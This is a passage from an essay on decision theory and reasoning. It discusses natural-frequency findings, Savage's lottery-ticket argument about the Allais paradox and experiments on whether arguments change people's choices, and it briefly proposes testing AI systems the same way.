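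We can also ask whether an ability extends beyond the conditions that produced it. Someone told that rain was forecast on 44 of 100 mornings, and that it rained on 32 of those 44 days, can see that the chance of rain after such a forecast is 32 in 44. The same problem is harder if she is told only that it rains on 40% of days and that the forecast is right 80% of the time. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people without statistical training reached Bayesian answers up to half the time when given counts, and much less often when given probabilities. This suggests a mechanism suited to counting events. Someone who has learned Bayes's theorem can solve both versions, partly because she understands the theorem.

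The most direct evidence would come from agents who change how they decide after following an argument. Leonard Savage, whose own axioms rule out the Allais pattern, admitted in 1954 that he had at first been drawn to it. He then imagined the options as lotteries with 100 tickets. With prizes of $1 million and $5 million, they look like this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
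|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for sure | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| The alternative to the sure million | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 10% chance of $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option Savage picks. Tickets 1 to 11 present the same choice in both pairs, so he concluded that he should choose the same way each time. He kept his preference for the sure million, switched to the 11% chance in the second pair, and believed he had corrected an error.

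Not everyone responds as Savage did. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in 1974 that most students who made Allais's choices kept to them after reading arguments on both sides. In a 2022 experiment, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy. Many endorsed the standard axioms, and often revised their choices when shown that these violated the axioms. Endorsing an axiom beforehand may have made people more willing to revise, so the two results are compatible.

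People sometimes accept bad arguments, so the fact that an argument changes someone's mind does not prove it is sound. A better experiment would compare a sound argument for changing a decision procedure with an equally appealing one that contains a hidden mistake. If capable agents changed their procedure after the sound argument but found the mistake in the other, soundness would explain the difference, because the arguments were equally appealing. Researchers could run this test on AI systems trained under different rewards, provided the arguments were new to them.

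Even if evolution or training produced the ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, selection does not explain everything, because reason is still part of the explanation. A calculator's design explains why it can add, but to explain why it displays 7336 after someone enters 6288 and 1048, we also need the fact that 7336 is their sum. Similarly, evolution may explain why Savage could follow an argument about lottery tickets, but we need the argument itself to explain why he changed his preference in the direction he did.
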